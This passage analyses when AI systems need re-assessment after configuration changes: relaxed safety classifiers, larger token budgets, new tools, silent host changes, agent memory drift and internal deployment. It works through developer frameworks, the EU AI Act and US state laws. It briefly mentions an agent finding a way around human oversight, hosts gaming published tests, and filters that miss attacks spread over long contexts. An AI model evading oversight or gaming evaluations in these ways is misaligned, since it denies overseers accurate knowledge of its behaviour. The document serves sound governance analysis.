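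The case for such a release depends on at least three things besides Fable 5's weights: a classifier must recognise the requests that need diverting, the weaker model must be weak enough, and any list of exempt users must stay short. Anthropic could change any of these in an afternoon. Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifier diverts 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and Anthropic relaxes it to reduce complaints from legitimate users. If it then diverts 95, its success rate has fallen by only 4 points, but five times as many dangerous requests reach the stronger model.

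Anthropic's policy is less strict about a change in inference configuration than about a new model. The company promises either to keep its safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. It makes a firmer commitment on chemical and biological weapons, where it plans to keep protections at least as robust as its current ones.

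Developers should be able to alter a classifier as soon as attackers find a way around it, without waiting for a new report. But the policy lets them report a relaxed safeguard as late as a tightened one, although only the relaxed one is likely to cause harm.

### Testing later configurations in advance

A developer can avoid many re-evaluations by first testing the model with better tools and more computation than customers will get. If the model can't do anything dangerous under those conditions, weaker configurations should be safe too. The developer can then raise a token limit or add a familiar tool without evaluating the model again. This is similar to testing a recruitment tool across its full range of settings before its conformity assessment.

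How much this covers depends on what the testers try. Google seeks to use scaffolding and inference compute suited to the systems people will probably build with the model. Meta assesses risk with "maximum elicitation in mind", but refers to the scaffolding and tools available in the proposed deployment, so the original tests do not cover a tool that Meta adds a year later. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI aims to approximate the full ability an attacker could get out of the model by using the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available at the time.

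Google also sets "alert thresholds" below the levels it considers dangerous, which are meant to warn when a model might become dangerous before its next full assessment. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks at the largest token budget tested, and the developer has decided that 35% would be dangerous. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 points, the model will cross the 15-point margin at about 32 times the tested budget (10^1.5 ≈ 32). If somebody then publishes a scaffold that adds 8 points at every budget, the margin falls to 7 points, and the model will cross it at about five times the tested budget (10^0.7 ≈ 5).

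In this example, other people's ideas used up more than half of the developer's margin even though the developer changed nothing. Google recognises the problem and may test more often or adjust its thresholds if progress is fast enough to make the buffer inadequate.

An earlier evaluation also stops covering a deployment that goes outside the tested range, for example because the model gets a kind of tool that no tester tried. It may never have covered the deployment if performance was still rising steeply at the highest budget tested. A similar problem arises when a test is so easy that the model solves every task, because the score can't rise and a tester can't tell a small improvement from a very large one.

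Safeguards need to be evaluated separately from a model's abilities. Tests with ample tools and compute can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that conclusion doesn't depend on any filter. If the model has the ability, the same tests show only how much its filters must block. Mythos-class models have such abilities, so Anthropic could not have used even careful ability tests to justify a weaker filter.

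Google's framework also lets the company move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, provided that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. Sometimes this will be right because the original threshold was too cautious, but a company could also do it to avoid costly safeguards. Singh's difficulties with tolerances chosen after testing are a reason for Google to publish the old threshold, the new one and its reasons for the change.

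### Who decides, and whether the rules bind

At each of the four companies, the company's own staff decide whether a change it wants to make is material. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve each Risk Report and any resulting release plans. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, if they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

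Anthropic goes furthest in involving outside reviewers. It must commission an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right.

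Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and its board can change it after consulting the trust. In the February rewrite, the company gave up even its promise to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. It argued that a careful developer that paused alone might leave the field to careless ones. A customer or regulator who had relied on the fourfold trigger had no way to keep it in force.

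### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

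The act doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires each of these large developers to explain, in a published framework, how it decides when a modification is big enough to need a new report. The act also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so each must follow the definition it writes. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Lawyers could disagree about whether a configuration change can create a "substantially modified version" of a model. The act defines a frontier model by the total computation used for its original training run, fine-tuning and other material modifications, which suggests that the legislators had retraining in mind. But the phrase "substantially modified version" does not mention weights. A model with a new code-execution tool and a new scaffold is a different version in the ordinary sense, and the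 developer's report is meant to tell the public about catastrophic risks, which a tool can increase. The broader reading seems better, but a developer whose framework adopts the narrower one would have a respectable defence.

SB 53 is a disclosure law, so it doesn't directly require developers to repeat a test. But a large developer that released a substantially modified model would find it awkward to publish a summary of risk assessments done on a different version.

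New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's SB 53. From 1 January 2027, it will require a similar report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, and it also leaves "substantially modified" undefined. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) mentions Illinois as another state with a framework inspired by SB 53.

Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. The state must still decide how detailed the companies' frameworks have to be, which matters a good deal for configuration changes. If a company promises new reports for "significant" modifications, the attorney general has very little to enforce. A promise to issue a new report whenever a default token budget rises more than tenfold above the tested level would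 be easy to check.

The frameworks that California can enforce may not be the best-known ones. Anthropic addresses the requirements of California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers its duties under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Its Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the governance framework requires an update if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise the risk. A regulator or customer who wants to know what a company must do about a new tool should therefore start with the compliance document.

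### OpenAI's reviews between stages

Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, a model must also pass a review before it moves from research to internal deployment to staff, and another before external deployment to customers. During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds.

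These reviews treat configuration seriously. Giving a research model internet access, or making it available to thousands of employees, does not change its weights but makes an accident much more likely. Each review also happens at a point engineers can recognise, so it is harder to skip than one that depends on someone noticing a "material" change.

The weakness is that release is the last boundary, so when OpenAI gives a released model a new tool or a larger inference budget, the company has to rely on the trigger for changed deployment conditions in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) starts even earlier than release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring safety documentation before OpenAI continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. That would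 catch dangerous training, but a released model may become more dangerous without further training.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The reported commitments cover general risk management and don't include a trigger for re-evaluating a released model after its tools, budget or safeguards change.

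The standards meant to fill in the details could still include a rule on when to repeat the tests. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Auditors need requirements to check a company against, so a standard that required a log of every change to a frontier model's default tools and token limits would be useful even without such a rule.

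A company that ignored such a standard would probably face little more than embarrassment. Kanchwala (2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, might help more than periodic audits. Anthropic has begun working with them, and its chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that legislation should require them, along with risk assessments and testing. They could see a new default setting the week it went live and ask what tests supported it, whereas an annual auditor would have to find it among thousands of other changes.

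### Ten times the tokens and a new tool

Suppose a developer evaluated a model's hacking ability with 5 million tokens per task and no means of running code. It considered success on 30% of the tasks dangerous, found a rate of 12%, and released the model. A year later, it wants to offer customers 50 million tokens and a tool that runs code. The weights stay the same. These invented results show what a full set of tests might find:

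| | Without code execution | With code execution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 12% | 16% |
| 50 million tokens | 20% | 34% |

If two teams each tested one of the changes, both would approve. The larger budget alone adds 8 points and the tool alone adds 4, which suggests a combined rate of 24%, below 30%. The actual combined rate is 34% because the changes reinforce each other. A model that can run code can check its own work, and AISI's results suggest that extra tokens help most when a model can do this. The developer therefore has to test the combination that customers will get.

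The frameworks would lead to different decisions about whether to run that test:

- Meta's rules fit the case best. Code execution is one of its own examples, so it would need a new preparedness report if the change materially raised the model's hacking ability.
- OpenAI would probably have to evaluate the model again, because reports based on a smaller budget and no tool no longer describe what it is offering.
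- Google's two conditions would both be met at 34%. But there has been no post-training run, so somebody would have to think of making the comparison.
- Anthropic could treat the model as one it had already released, and leave the change to the next Risk Report. Its trigger for single models doesn't mention hacking in any case.

Meta's and OpenAI's triggers are partly circular, since a company has to know that a change is material before it is required to run the evaluation that would show this. A sensible solution is for the developer to test the new configuration on a small sample of tasks first, then run the full evaluation unless the result is clearly below the dangerous level.

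If the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, its position is clearer, because Measure 7.6 lists additional tools and more inference compute among the changes that can require a new assessment before release. In California, a large developer would have to check its own definition of "substantially modified". If that definition covered only retraining, the developer might lawfully offer the new configuration without publishing another report, even at 34%.

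The answer would be different if the developer had originally tested the model with 100 million tokens and a code-execution tool, and found it safe without filters. The new offer would then fall within the tested range, and the developer could rely on the old results unless better scaffolds had appeared since. But if the original case for release had relied on filters, the developer would also have to check that they still worked. A monitor built for short conversations may miss an attack that is spread over 50 million tokens or appears only in the code the model runs.

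## Changes that a review of one update misses

Most of the rules described so far apply when someone decides to change one system and then reviews the effects of that change. Such a review can miss a harmful change because it is one in a series of small changes, because the harm appears in a different system, or because a hosting company made the change without telling anyone. An AI agent can also build up memories that alter its behaviour, and a company may keep adjusting a system that no outsider sees.

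### Small losses that add up

If a hospital's assistant loses half a point in each of ten updates, it loses five points in total. If the hospital's team allows a loss of one point and compares each version with the one before, all ten updates pass. If it instead compares each version with the assessed one, the third update fails because the loss has reached 1.5 points.

Small changes are also harder to detect than their total. On a test of 1,000 questions, a change of half a percentage point is five answers, which a team could easily attribute to chance, while a change of five points is fifty. Different teams may make the updates. If one team shortens the answers, another tightens a filter and a third moves to cheaper hardware, each can truthfully report that its own change made almost no difference.

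The FDA's comparison with the most recently cleared version deals with this problem. The AI Act is weaker because it defines a substantial modification as "a change", which a provider could read as allowing it to judge each update alone. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, see a similar weakness in the EU's Code of Practice. A developer could call every step immaterial and never make an unscheduled update to its report, even if the steps together made the model much more capable. For a developer's most capable models on the market, the six-monthly report limits how long such changes can go unreported.

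CERRE suggests a safeguard for the AI Act in which providers would periodically check whether a series of small updates had added up to a substantial modification. Without waiting for that, a provider can compare every update with the assessed version, as long as it can still run that version. The provider should also store the assessed version's answers to a fixed set of cases, along with its scores, so that it can mark old and new answers with the same software if a vendor withdraws the old model.

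### A better risk score with worse results

CERRE describes a hospital that runs four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own conformity assessment:

- System A estimates a surgical patient's risk of dying or having major complications within 30 days.
- System B suggests anaesthetic doses during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
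- System C monitors vital signs on the ward. It raises the alarm sooner for high-risk patients and later for low-risk ones, to spare staff false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from System C's estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate.

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor had declared such updates in a change control plan, so this update is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of Systems B and C validated their products with System A's old scores.

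A hypothetical example shows how this could hurt patients. Suppose the old version of System A overstated many elderly patients' risk, and the new version moves 200 of them from the high-risk class to the low-risk class. Of these, 20 deteriorate after surgery. System C would have detected 18 of the 20 with the stricter alarm limits for high-risk patients, but it detects only 14 with the looser limits for low-risk patients. The hospital misses four more patients, even though System A has improved and System C is unchanged. The looser limits suited the patients whom the old version classed as low-risk, but that class now includes frailer people.

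The other 180 patients probably set off fewer false alarms, so the hospital might still prefer the new arrangement, but nobody has made that choice. The system that changed still complies with its assessment, while the other system works less well even though it has not changed. CERRE thinks it is unclear where the modification lies in such a case, or who should be responsible for it.

Article 25(4) of the AI Act may help a little. It requires suppliers of systems or services used in a high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and technical access needed for compliance. But if the hospital connected the four systems itself, the vendors of Systems A and C may have no agreement with each other.

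The hospital is probably the only party that can see the whole chain, so it needs a record of which systems use which outputs. When System A's vendor announces an update, the hospital can run the last few months of patient data through both versions and compare the resulting doses and alarms. If System C needs new limits, System A could supply both scores for a while, the old one for System C and the new one for the doctors. These steps are possible only if the vendor gives notice before the update goes live.

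### Hosts that change settings without notice

For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 model services from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They sent each service a very short prompt and recorded the probabilities it returned for the most likely first tokens. These values fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, so they compared averages over many requests to look for a lasting shift.

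Researchers found 37 likely changes at seven companies. All but three involved openly released models, whose weights anyone can download and serve. Among the hosts, the rate was about 2.2 changes per service per year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. A deployer that assesses its system once a year could therefore be relying on a service that has changed twice since the last assessment.

Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring with their method would cost $0.14 a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. In their laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It works only on services that return probabilities, which were 23% of those they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts. It also can't show what changed or whether the answers got worse.

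Services with the same model name can also differ from each other at any one time. In August 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues compared DeepSeek's official service with six other hosts (*Ventor-QTest*, 2026). They sent each host 600 requests for a single token, spread over 12 prompts, and counted how often each token came back. All six differed from the official service by more than chance would explain, while a second sample from the official service did not.

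The size of these differences had little detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so a deployer that checks a new host with a short quiz may find nothing wrong. Long tasks could be more sensitive, because one bad step can spoil later ones. On DigitalOcean, whose longer outputs deviated most in the worst runs, the model passed 82.6% of the TerminalBench tasks with the least exposure to the model and 13.6% of those with the most. This is weak evidence, since longer tasks tend to be harder on any host, and the gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison did not widen steadily.

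A measurable difference can also have a trivial cause. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that one statistical test flagged a service as different every time because its answers were missing a space at the start. *DiFR* (2025) reports large differences among five public services for the same small Llama model. Heavy quantization could explain them, but so could a different template for formatting the conversation.

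Hosts of the same model can differ in more than the text of their answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that such hosts differed in speed, context length and error handling in late 2025, and that speed changed over time. When a request failed, some hosts reported success but returned an empty answer. A hospital's software might then show a blank summary, and a doctor could conclude that the record contained nothing important. The study did not measure the quality of answers, and several of the researchers work for the company that supplied the data, which routes customers' requests between hosts.

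Moonshot AI, which makes the open Kimi models, received complaints that the models scored poorly on tests when other companies hosted them. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these cases came from wrong sampling settings, but further tests showed widespread differences between hosts. Moonshot has published most of its tests and promises a public leaderboard of hosts. One test requires long mathematical answers because short ones may not reveal cache faults and damage from quantization. A full run of the tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, which is easier for a hosting company to arrange than for a small deployer.

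Wu and colleagues warn that a host could recognise published test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so deployers should mix in cases that look like their ordinary traffic.

CERRE finds that the AI Act contains few rules on notice between vendors and deployers, in either direction. Deployers therefore have to rely mostly on contracts for protection. A contract could fix a dated model version, specify the numerical precision and context length, and require notice before any of these changes. For a high-risk system, these terms would fit naturally in the written agreement under Article 25(4). The deployer can then run a small daily check and repeat its full tests when the check detects a shift.

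### Agents that drift during use

An agent's behavior can change over a month even if neither its vendor nor its owner has edited anything. Suppose the retailer's recruitment tool is now an agent that keeps notes between sessions. Recruiters often pass over applicants with career gaps, so the agent saves a note that recruiters prefer uninterrupted employment. Its later shortlists include fewer parents returning to work.

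*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change. Ordinary adaptation, such as choosing among documented tools, and continued training on what happens in use fall under the usual rule for changes that the initial assessment covered. The third and hardest kind is unplanned drift, in which an agent combines tools in new ways, accumulates memories that shift its behaviour, or finds a way around human oversight.

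The provider of a high-risk system must show that the system stays within the limits of its assessment. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider can't show this if it can't distinguish unplanned drift from ordinary randomness. In their view, such a provider fails the Act's requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring, and so can't lawfully put the agent on the EU market. They call this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk".

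The paper, dated April 2026, gives August 2026 as the expected start of enforcement for the high-risk rules, but legislators have since postponed those rules to December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the paper's argument is a warning to companies designing agents now.

The argument is fairly strong as an account of what the rules will require, partly because it does not require proof that an agent has drifted. A provider with no means of noticing drift has failed to monitor its system, whether or not the system has changed. But "cannot detect" needs a limit, because no test could reveal every change in an agent's behaviour, and a rule that demanded one would exclude all high-risk agents. A more reasonable rule would require providers to be able to detect drift large enough to affect compliance.

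A provider can also give an agent fewer ways to drift. If the recruitment agent loses its notes after each session and can use only five approved tools, it can't build up a preference for candidates with uninterrupted employment. But it would be less useful to the recruiters, who would have to repeat their instructions.

A tester can tell drift from random variation by running the same 500 applications through the agent several times and repeating the exercise a month later. Nannini and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that the two become indistinguishable unless the provider can replay the agent's tool choices, memory and policies. Saved copies of the agent's state are still valuable, because the tester can run the applications on a copy without adding to the live agent's memory. The retailer can also compare the two copies, find the note about career gaps, delete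 it and check that the shortlists recover.

The minimum they propose for providers includes:

- saved copies of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals
- continuous monitoring against the assessed baseline
- automatic alarms when behaviour moves beyond set limits
- a written procedure for deciding whether a change is a substantial modification.

Saved memories can conflict with data protection law. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority advised in February 2026 that an agent's memory needs strict retention periods and that people must be able to have their data erased from it. A copy the retailer keeps for years as evidence may contain details an applicant has asked the retailer to delete. The easiest solution is probably to keep personal details out of the agent's long-term notes, or store them separately so that staff can erase them from every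 copy.

### Systems that never leave the company

Regulators have the most difficulty tracking systems that a developer uses only internally. Kwon and Casper point out that such systems often have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than public products. Staff may use a version that complies with any request, let it edit the company's code, or change its system prompt. No customer depends on a stable version, so there may be no release date to trigger an assessment.

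Suppose a developer assesses a coding agent in January, when it can only read one codebase. In February, engineers give it permission to edit the code, then to start experiments, then to direct other agents, with each change taking a few minutes. By March the company relies on the agent for important work, but nobody could say which day it was deployed.

Kwon and Casper compare how four sets of rules treat internal use. The table gives the position they describe as of January 2026.

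| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What prompts a new look? | What do regulators see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, except for pure scientific research | A material change, as judged by the developer | Mainly the developer's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but "extensive" use is undefined | Quarterly summaries, plus the developer's own criteria for a substantial modification | Confidential summaries, and incidents within 15 days |
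| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same gap | The same as in California | Confidential summaries, a register of developers, and incidents within 72 hours |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | In part, since its ban on non-compliant deployment covers only systems that leave the company | Annual updates to Congress | Code, data and weights on request |

In the EU, the uncertainty comes from the difference between systems and models. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so internal systems are probably covered. But developers have to file the detailed Model Report when they place a model on the market. A recital treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would bring most internal models within the Act, but they expect regulators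 to see mainly general descriptions of how developers manage risk.

The state laws call for more regular information, but if a developer widened the coding agent's permissions just after filing a quarterly summary, nearly three months could pass before the next one. That summary wouldn't have to include the underlying test results, and neither state has an independent way to check it. The federal bill would give officials much deeper access, but they would already have to know which companies to ask.

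Kwon and Casper consider several remedies without choosing among them. Duties could depend on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. These criteria follow the risk closely, but regulators can't easily verify them. A limit on total inference compute would be easier to check, but heavy use doesn't necessarily make a system dangerous.

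They also suggest that developers keep an auditable log of modifications, evaluations and incidents. This seems to suit configuration changes best. The coding agent gained its new permissions one at a time, and a company's access-control software would normally record each of them anyway. An inspector or embedded evaluator could see from the log that an agent assessed with read access now directs other agents.

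### When people can't tell what an update changed

An update can pass every review and still mislead the people who rely on the system. Philosophers call this problem update opacity, which occurs when expert users can't explain why the same input now produces a different output. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) attributes it to information that nobody recorded, that users can't access, or that is too technical to use in the time available.

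Their example is a system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre or wait. After eight months, new software on the hospital's scanners alters the images, so the vendor retrains the model and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall accuracy rises slightly and the system stays within its assessed limits. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice on borderline cases has changed.

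Four days later, a doctor follows a recommendation to wait, and the patient deteriorates. The vendor can show that the system was within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at installation, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. The doctor may have learned over eight months how far to trust the system with elderly patients, but that experience no longer applied after the change.

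Ferrario and Hatherley propose that providers tell users about an update only when the system has changed by more than a set threshold, because busy doctors would soon ignore notices about every update. The provider measures several aspects of the system, such as accuracy and results for particular groups, and calculates how far they have moved since the system was first deployed. One simple way is to add up the absolute differences. If overall accuracy rises by 1 point, false alarms fall by 1 point and transfers of elderly patients rise by 4 points, the total is 6. With a threshold of 5, the provider must tell users about the update, even though two of the three changes are improvements.

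Because the rule always compares the system with its original deployment, it also catches small changes that add up. But once the system has passed the threshold, every later update triggers another notice, even if it changes almost nothing. A hospital could avoid this by basing user notices on how much the system has changed since the last version it told staff about. For compliance, it should still compare the system with the assessed version.

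Different people also need different information. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short banner in the software doctors already use, showing which recommendations may differ and for whom. A doctor with more time could open a summary of the changes, while auditors would get the full test results. The system should record who has acknowledged the notice. If the provider decides a change is too small to announce, it should document that decision so others can review it.

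Patients and rejected job applicants won't see the banner, so each decision about them should carry a label that identifies the whole configuration. The label should change whenever anybody edits the prompt, moves a threshold or switches hosts, and it should lead to these records:

| Record | What it helps someone find out |
|---|---|
| Complete configuration at the time of the decision | Whether two people's cases went through the same system |
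| Assessed baseline and measured distance from it | How far small updates have taken the system |
| Versions of other systems that supplied inputs | Whether an update elsewhere altered the result |
| Host, promised precision and date of the last check | Whether a silent change may have occurred |
| Copy of an agent's memory and tools | Whether the agent had drifted |

With these records, a rejected applicant's lawyer could ask the retailer to rerun the application several times under the assessed settings. If the applicant made the shortlist in most of those runs, the changed configuration would be the likely reason for the rejection. The retailer can't record settings its vendor hides, so for those it should store the vendor's version label and the result of its own most recent check.

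## Which changes should trigger re-assessment

Records like these show what changed, but somebody has to decide beforehand which changes need a new assessment. The existing rules differ. The FDA's depend on how a change could affect patients, the EU's guidelines on general-purpose models rely mainly on training compute, and frontier developers largely decide for themselves.

### The case for including configuration

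The argument for including configuration changes is that assessment exists to control what a system does to people, so two changes with the same effect on people undermine the earlier assessment equally and should be treated the same. Suppose two hospitals each produce 5,000 patient summaries a day, and the share that omit a drug allergy rises from 1% to 2% at both, at one because it retrained its model and at the other because it added a line to the system prompt. Each hospital now produces 50 more dangerous summaries a day, so a rule that requires only the first to reassess its system would have to be justified by something other than the effect on patients.

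Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, reach a similar position from the user's side, pointing out that current obligations apply mainly to the model, while people use a larger system that includes prompts, filters, tools and routing. Afdideh and colleagues likewise hold that whether a change needs re-certification depends on the system's purpose, its risks and the rules that apply to it, as well as on the technique behind the change.

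It is reasonable to treat retraining more strictly than configuration changes because it can alter behaviour that nobody thought to test, whereas a provider can calculate exactly what a new cut-off does to a set of stored scores. Two changes with equal measured effects may therefore differ in their unmeasured effects. This justifies testing a retrained model more widely, but not exempting configuration changes altogether, because the effects of a new tool or prompt can be as hard to predict as those of light retraining.

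Settings are also easier to undo, but that reduces the harm only if somebody notices the problem quickly. Claude Code's users complained for weeks before Anthropic had found and fixed every cause.

An awkward consequence of the argument from effects is that an assessment can go out of date even when nobody has edited the system. A hospital that starts treating many more elderly patients may get worse results from the same configuration. Zhao separates changes to the configuration from changes in how people use a system and in how testers identify failures, because each can invalidate a different part of an assessment. The hospital would need to recheck its accuracy claims for the new mix of patients, but probably not its security tests.

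### Constant change

CERRE objects that a broad definition of substantial modification could discourage improvements, because frequent updating is intrinsic to how companies build and maintain AI systems. Leaving a system unchanged also carries risk because, as Ferrario and Hatherley note, the system gradually becomes less suited to a changing world.

This is a serious problem because AI systems change often. DeepSeek repeatedly changed the model behind the name deepseek-chat. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months, and a business using the service would have been making its own changes as well. If a company made 50 changes a year and each needed a six-week assessment, about six assessments would be under way at any time. The company would probably combine its changes into a few large releases, which would make it harder to tell which change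 had caused a fault.

These reasons are decisive against requiring a full re-assessment after every change, but much weaker against logging every change and running a short automatic test. CERRE wants routine changes to stay outside the substantial-modification rules in general, but how often a company makes a type of change doesn't determine how much harm it can do. Asking a model for shorter answers is about as routine as an edit can be, yet Anthropic's instruction to do so lowered a coding score by 3%.

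The objection is still a reason to keep the first check simple. If an engineer needs a day to decide whether each small edit matters, people will find ways to avoid classifying their edits as changes.

### Urgent safety fixes

A review can also do harm by delaying a fix. Suppose the hospital finds a fault that causes ten dangerous summaries a day, and an engineer can fix it with one line in the prompt. If the fix must wait for a 30-day review, doctors will receive 300 more dangerous summaries.

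Releasing the fix at once is also risky. Suppose it has a 5% chance of creating a new fault that causes 50 dangerous summaries a day, and staff would take three days to notice and undo it. The expected harm is 0.05 × 50 × 3 = 7.5 dangerous summaries, far below 300. But if staff took 120 days, the expected harm would be 300 and the hospital would gain nothing by hurrying. The case for skipping the queue therefore depends on close monitoring after release.

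The hospital could switch the assistant off until the review ends, and sometimes it should. Some other systems are dangerous to switch off. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, gives the example of a robot that is balancing or bearing a load when it stops.

Two requirements of the AI Act can conflict when a provider needs to fix a high-risk system quickly. Article 20 requires the provider to take corrective action immediately if it has reason to think that the system does not comply with the Act, while Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment if the correction is a substantial modification. Article 46 partly resolves this conflict by letting an authority allow a system onto its national market for a limited period before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. But the provider has to request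 and justify this exception, so it is little help when a patch must be released the same day.

A better rule would let providers release an urgent fix first and finish the tests afterwards, on these conditions:

- The release contains the fix and nothing else.
- The team first runs a short test of the fix and of the system's most important tasks.
- The provider tells the regulator within a day, in confidence if a public notice would show attackers where the weakness is.
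- The provider completes the remaining tests by a fixed date, such as two weeks later.

If the provider misses that date, the regulator should fine it or temporarily limit the affected feature rather than simply order it to remove the patch, because removing the patch would bring back the original danger.

Companies might call any rushed update a safety patch. The ban on adding other changes to a patch makes this less attractive. Regulators could also count each company's patches, since a very high number, such as forty a year, probably indicates some other problem. Even a sincere attempt to tighten a safeguard can go wrong. For example, a filter that blocks every mention of an overdose might stop a doctor from asking how to treat one. Regulators can therefore let companies postpone the full tests for an urgent patch, but should still require them.

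### The price of measuring effects

Detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2% can take about 1,100 cases, even when the hospital runs both configurations on the same cases. If a clinician takes three minutes to mark an answer, marking 1,100 answers takes 55 hours, or twice that if the hospital hasn't kept the old configuration's marked answers. A hospital can do that much marking for an important change, but not for every edit to a prompt.

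The European Commission made its own estimate of compliance costs when it proposed the Act in 2021. Its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives a one-off cost of €6,000–7,000 per application to meet the requirements, a recurring cost of €5,000–8,000, and €3,000–7,500 to verify compliance. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts compliance at up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, and verification at another 2–5%.

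Other cost estimates are higher. A support study for the Commission put compliance at 17% of investment, or about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites an estimate of €23,850–40,400 per system for products already under safety rules, attributing it to the Commission without naming the source document. The German AI Association puts the cost at €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article critical of the Act.

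Much of this disagreement concerns quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its products. CEPS (2021), a think tank that worked on the support study, estimates that a new system costs €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, but says that only companies without one would pay the full amount. The Commission left this cost out, and its staff argued that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the analyst Ben Mueller included it in a much higher estimate for the Center for Data Innovation.

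Mueller's point matters for a small company entering the market, but much less for later changes, because a company doesn't set up its quality management system again each time it edits a prompt.

None of these estimates covers the cost of repeating an assessment after a change. For illustration, assume that a full re-assessment costs €30,000, which is within Mills's range. Re-assessing monthly would then cost €360,000 a year, and re-assessing 50 times a year would cost €1.5 million. The frequency of re-assessment therefore matters far more than whether each one costs €25,000 or €35,000. Frequent re-assessment would burden small companies most, since the Commission expected their costs to be similar to those of large companies.

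### Why partial re-testing costs less

A provider rarely needs to repeat every test after a change. The EU's Blue Guide already allows manufacturers to skip tests of aspects that the change did not affect, and *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, describes how to identify those tests. The provider keeps a register of its evidence that lists each claim, the test behind it, the configuration tested, the date, and the components on which the result depends. When one of those components changes, the provider checks how much the evidence depends on it and how large the change is. Depending on the findings, the provider may only need to record the change, or it may also need to have a person confirm that the evidence still holds or run the test again.

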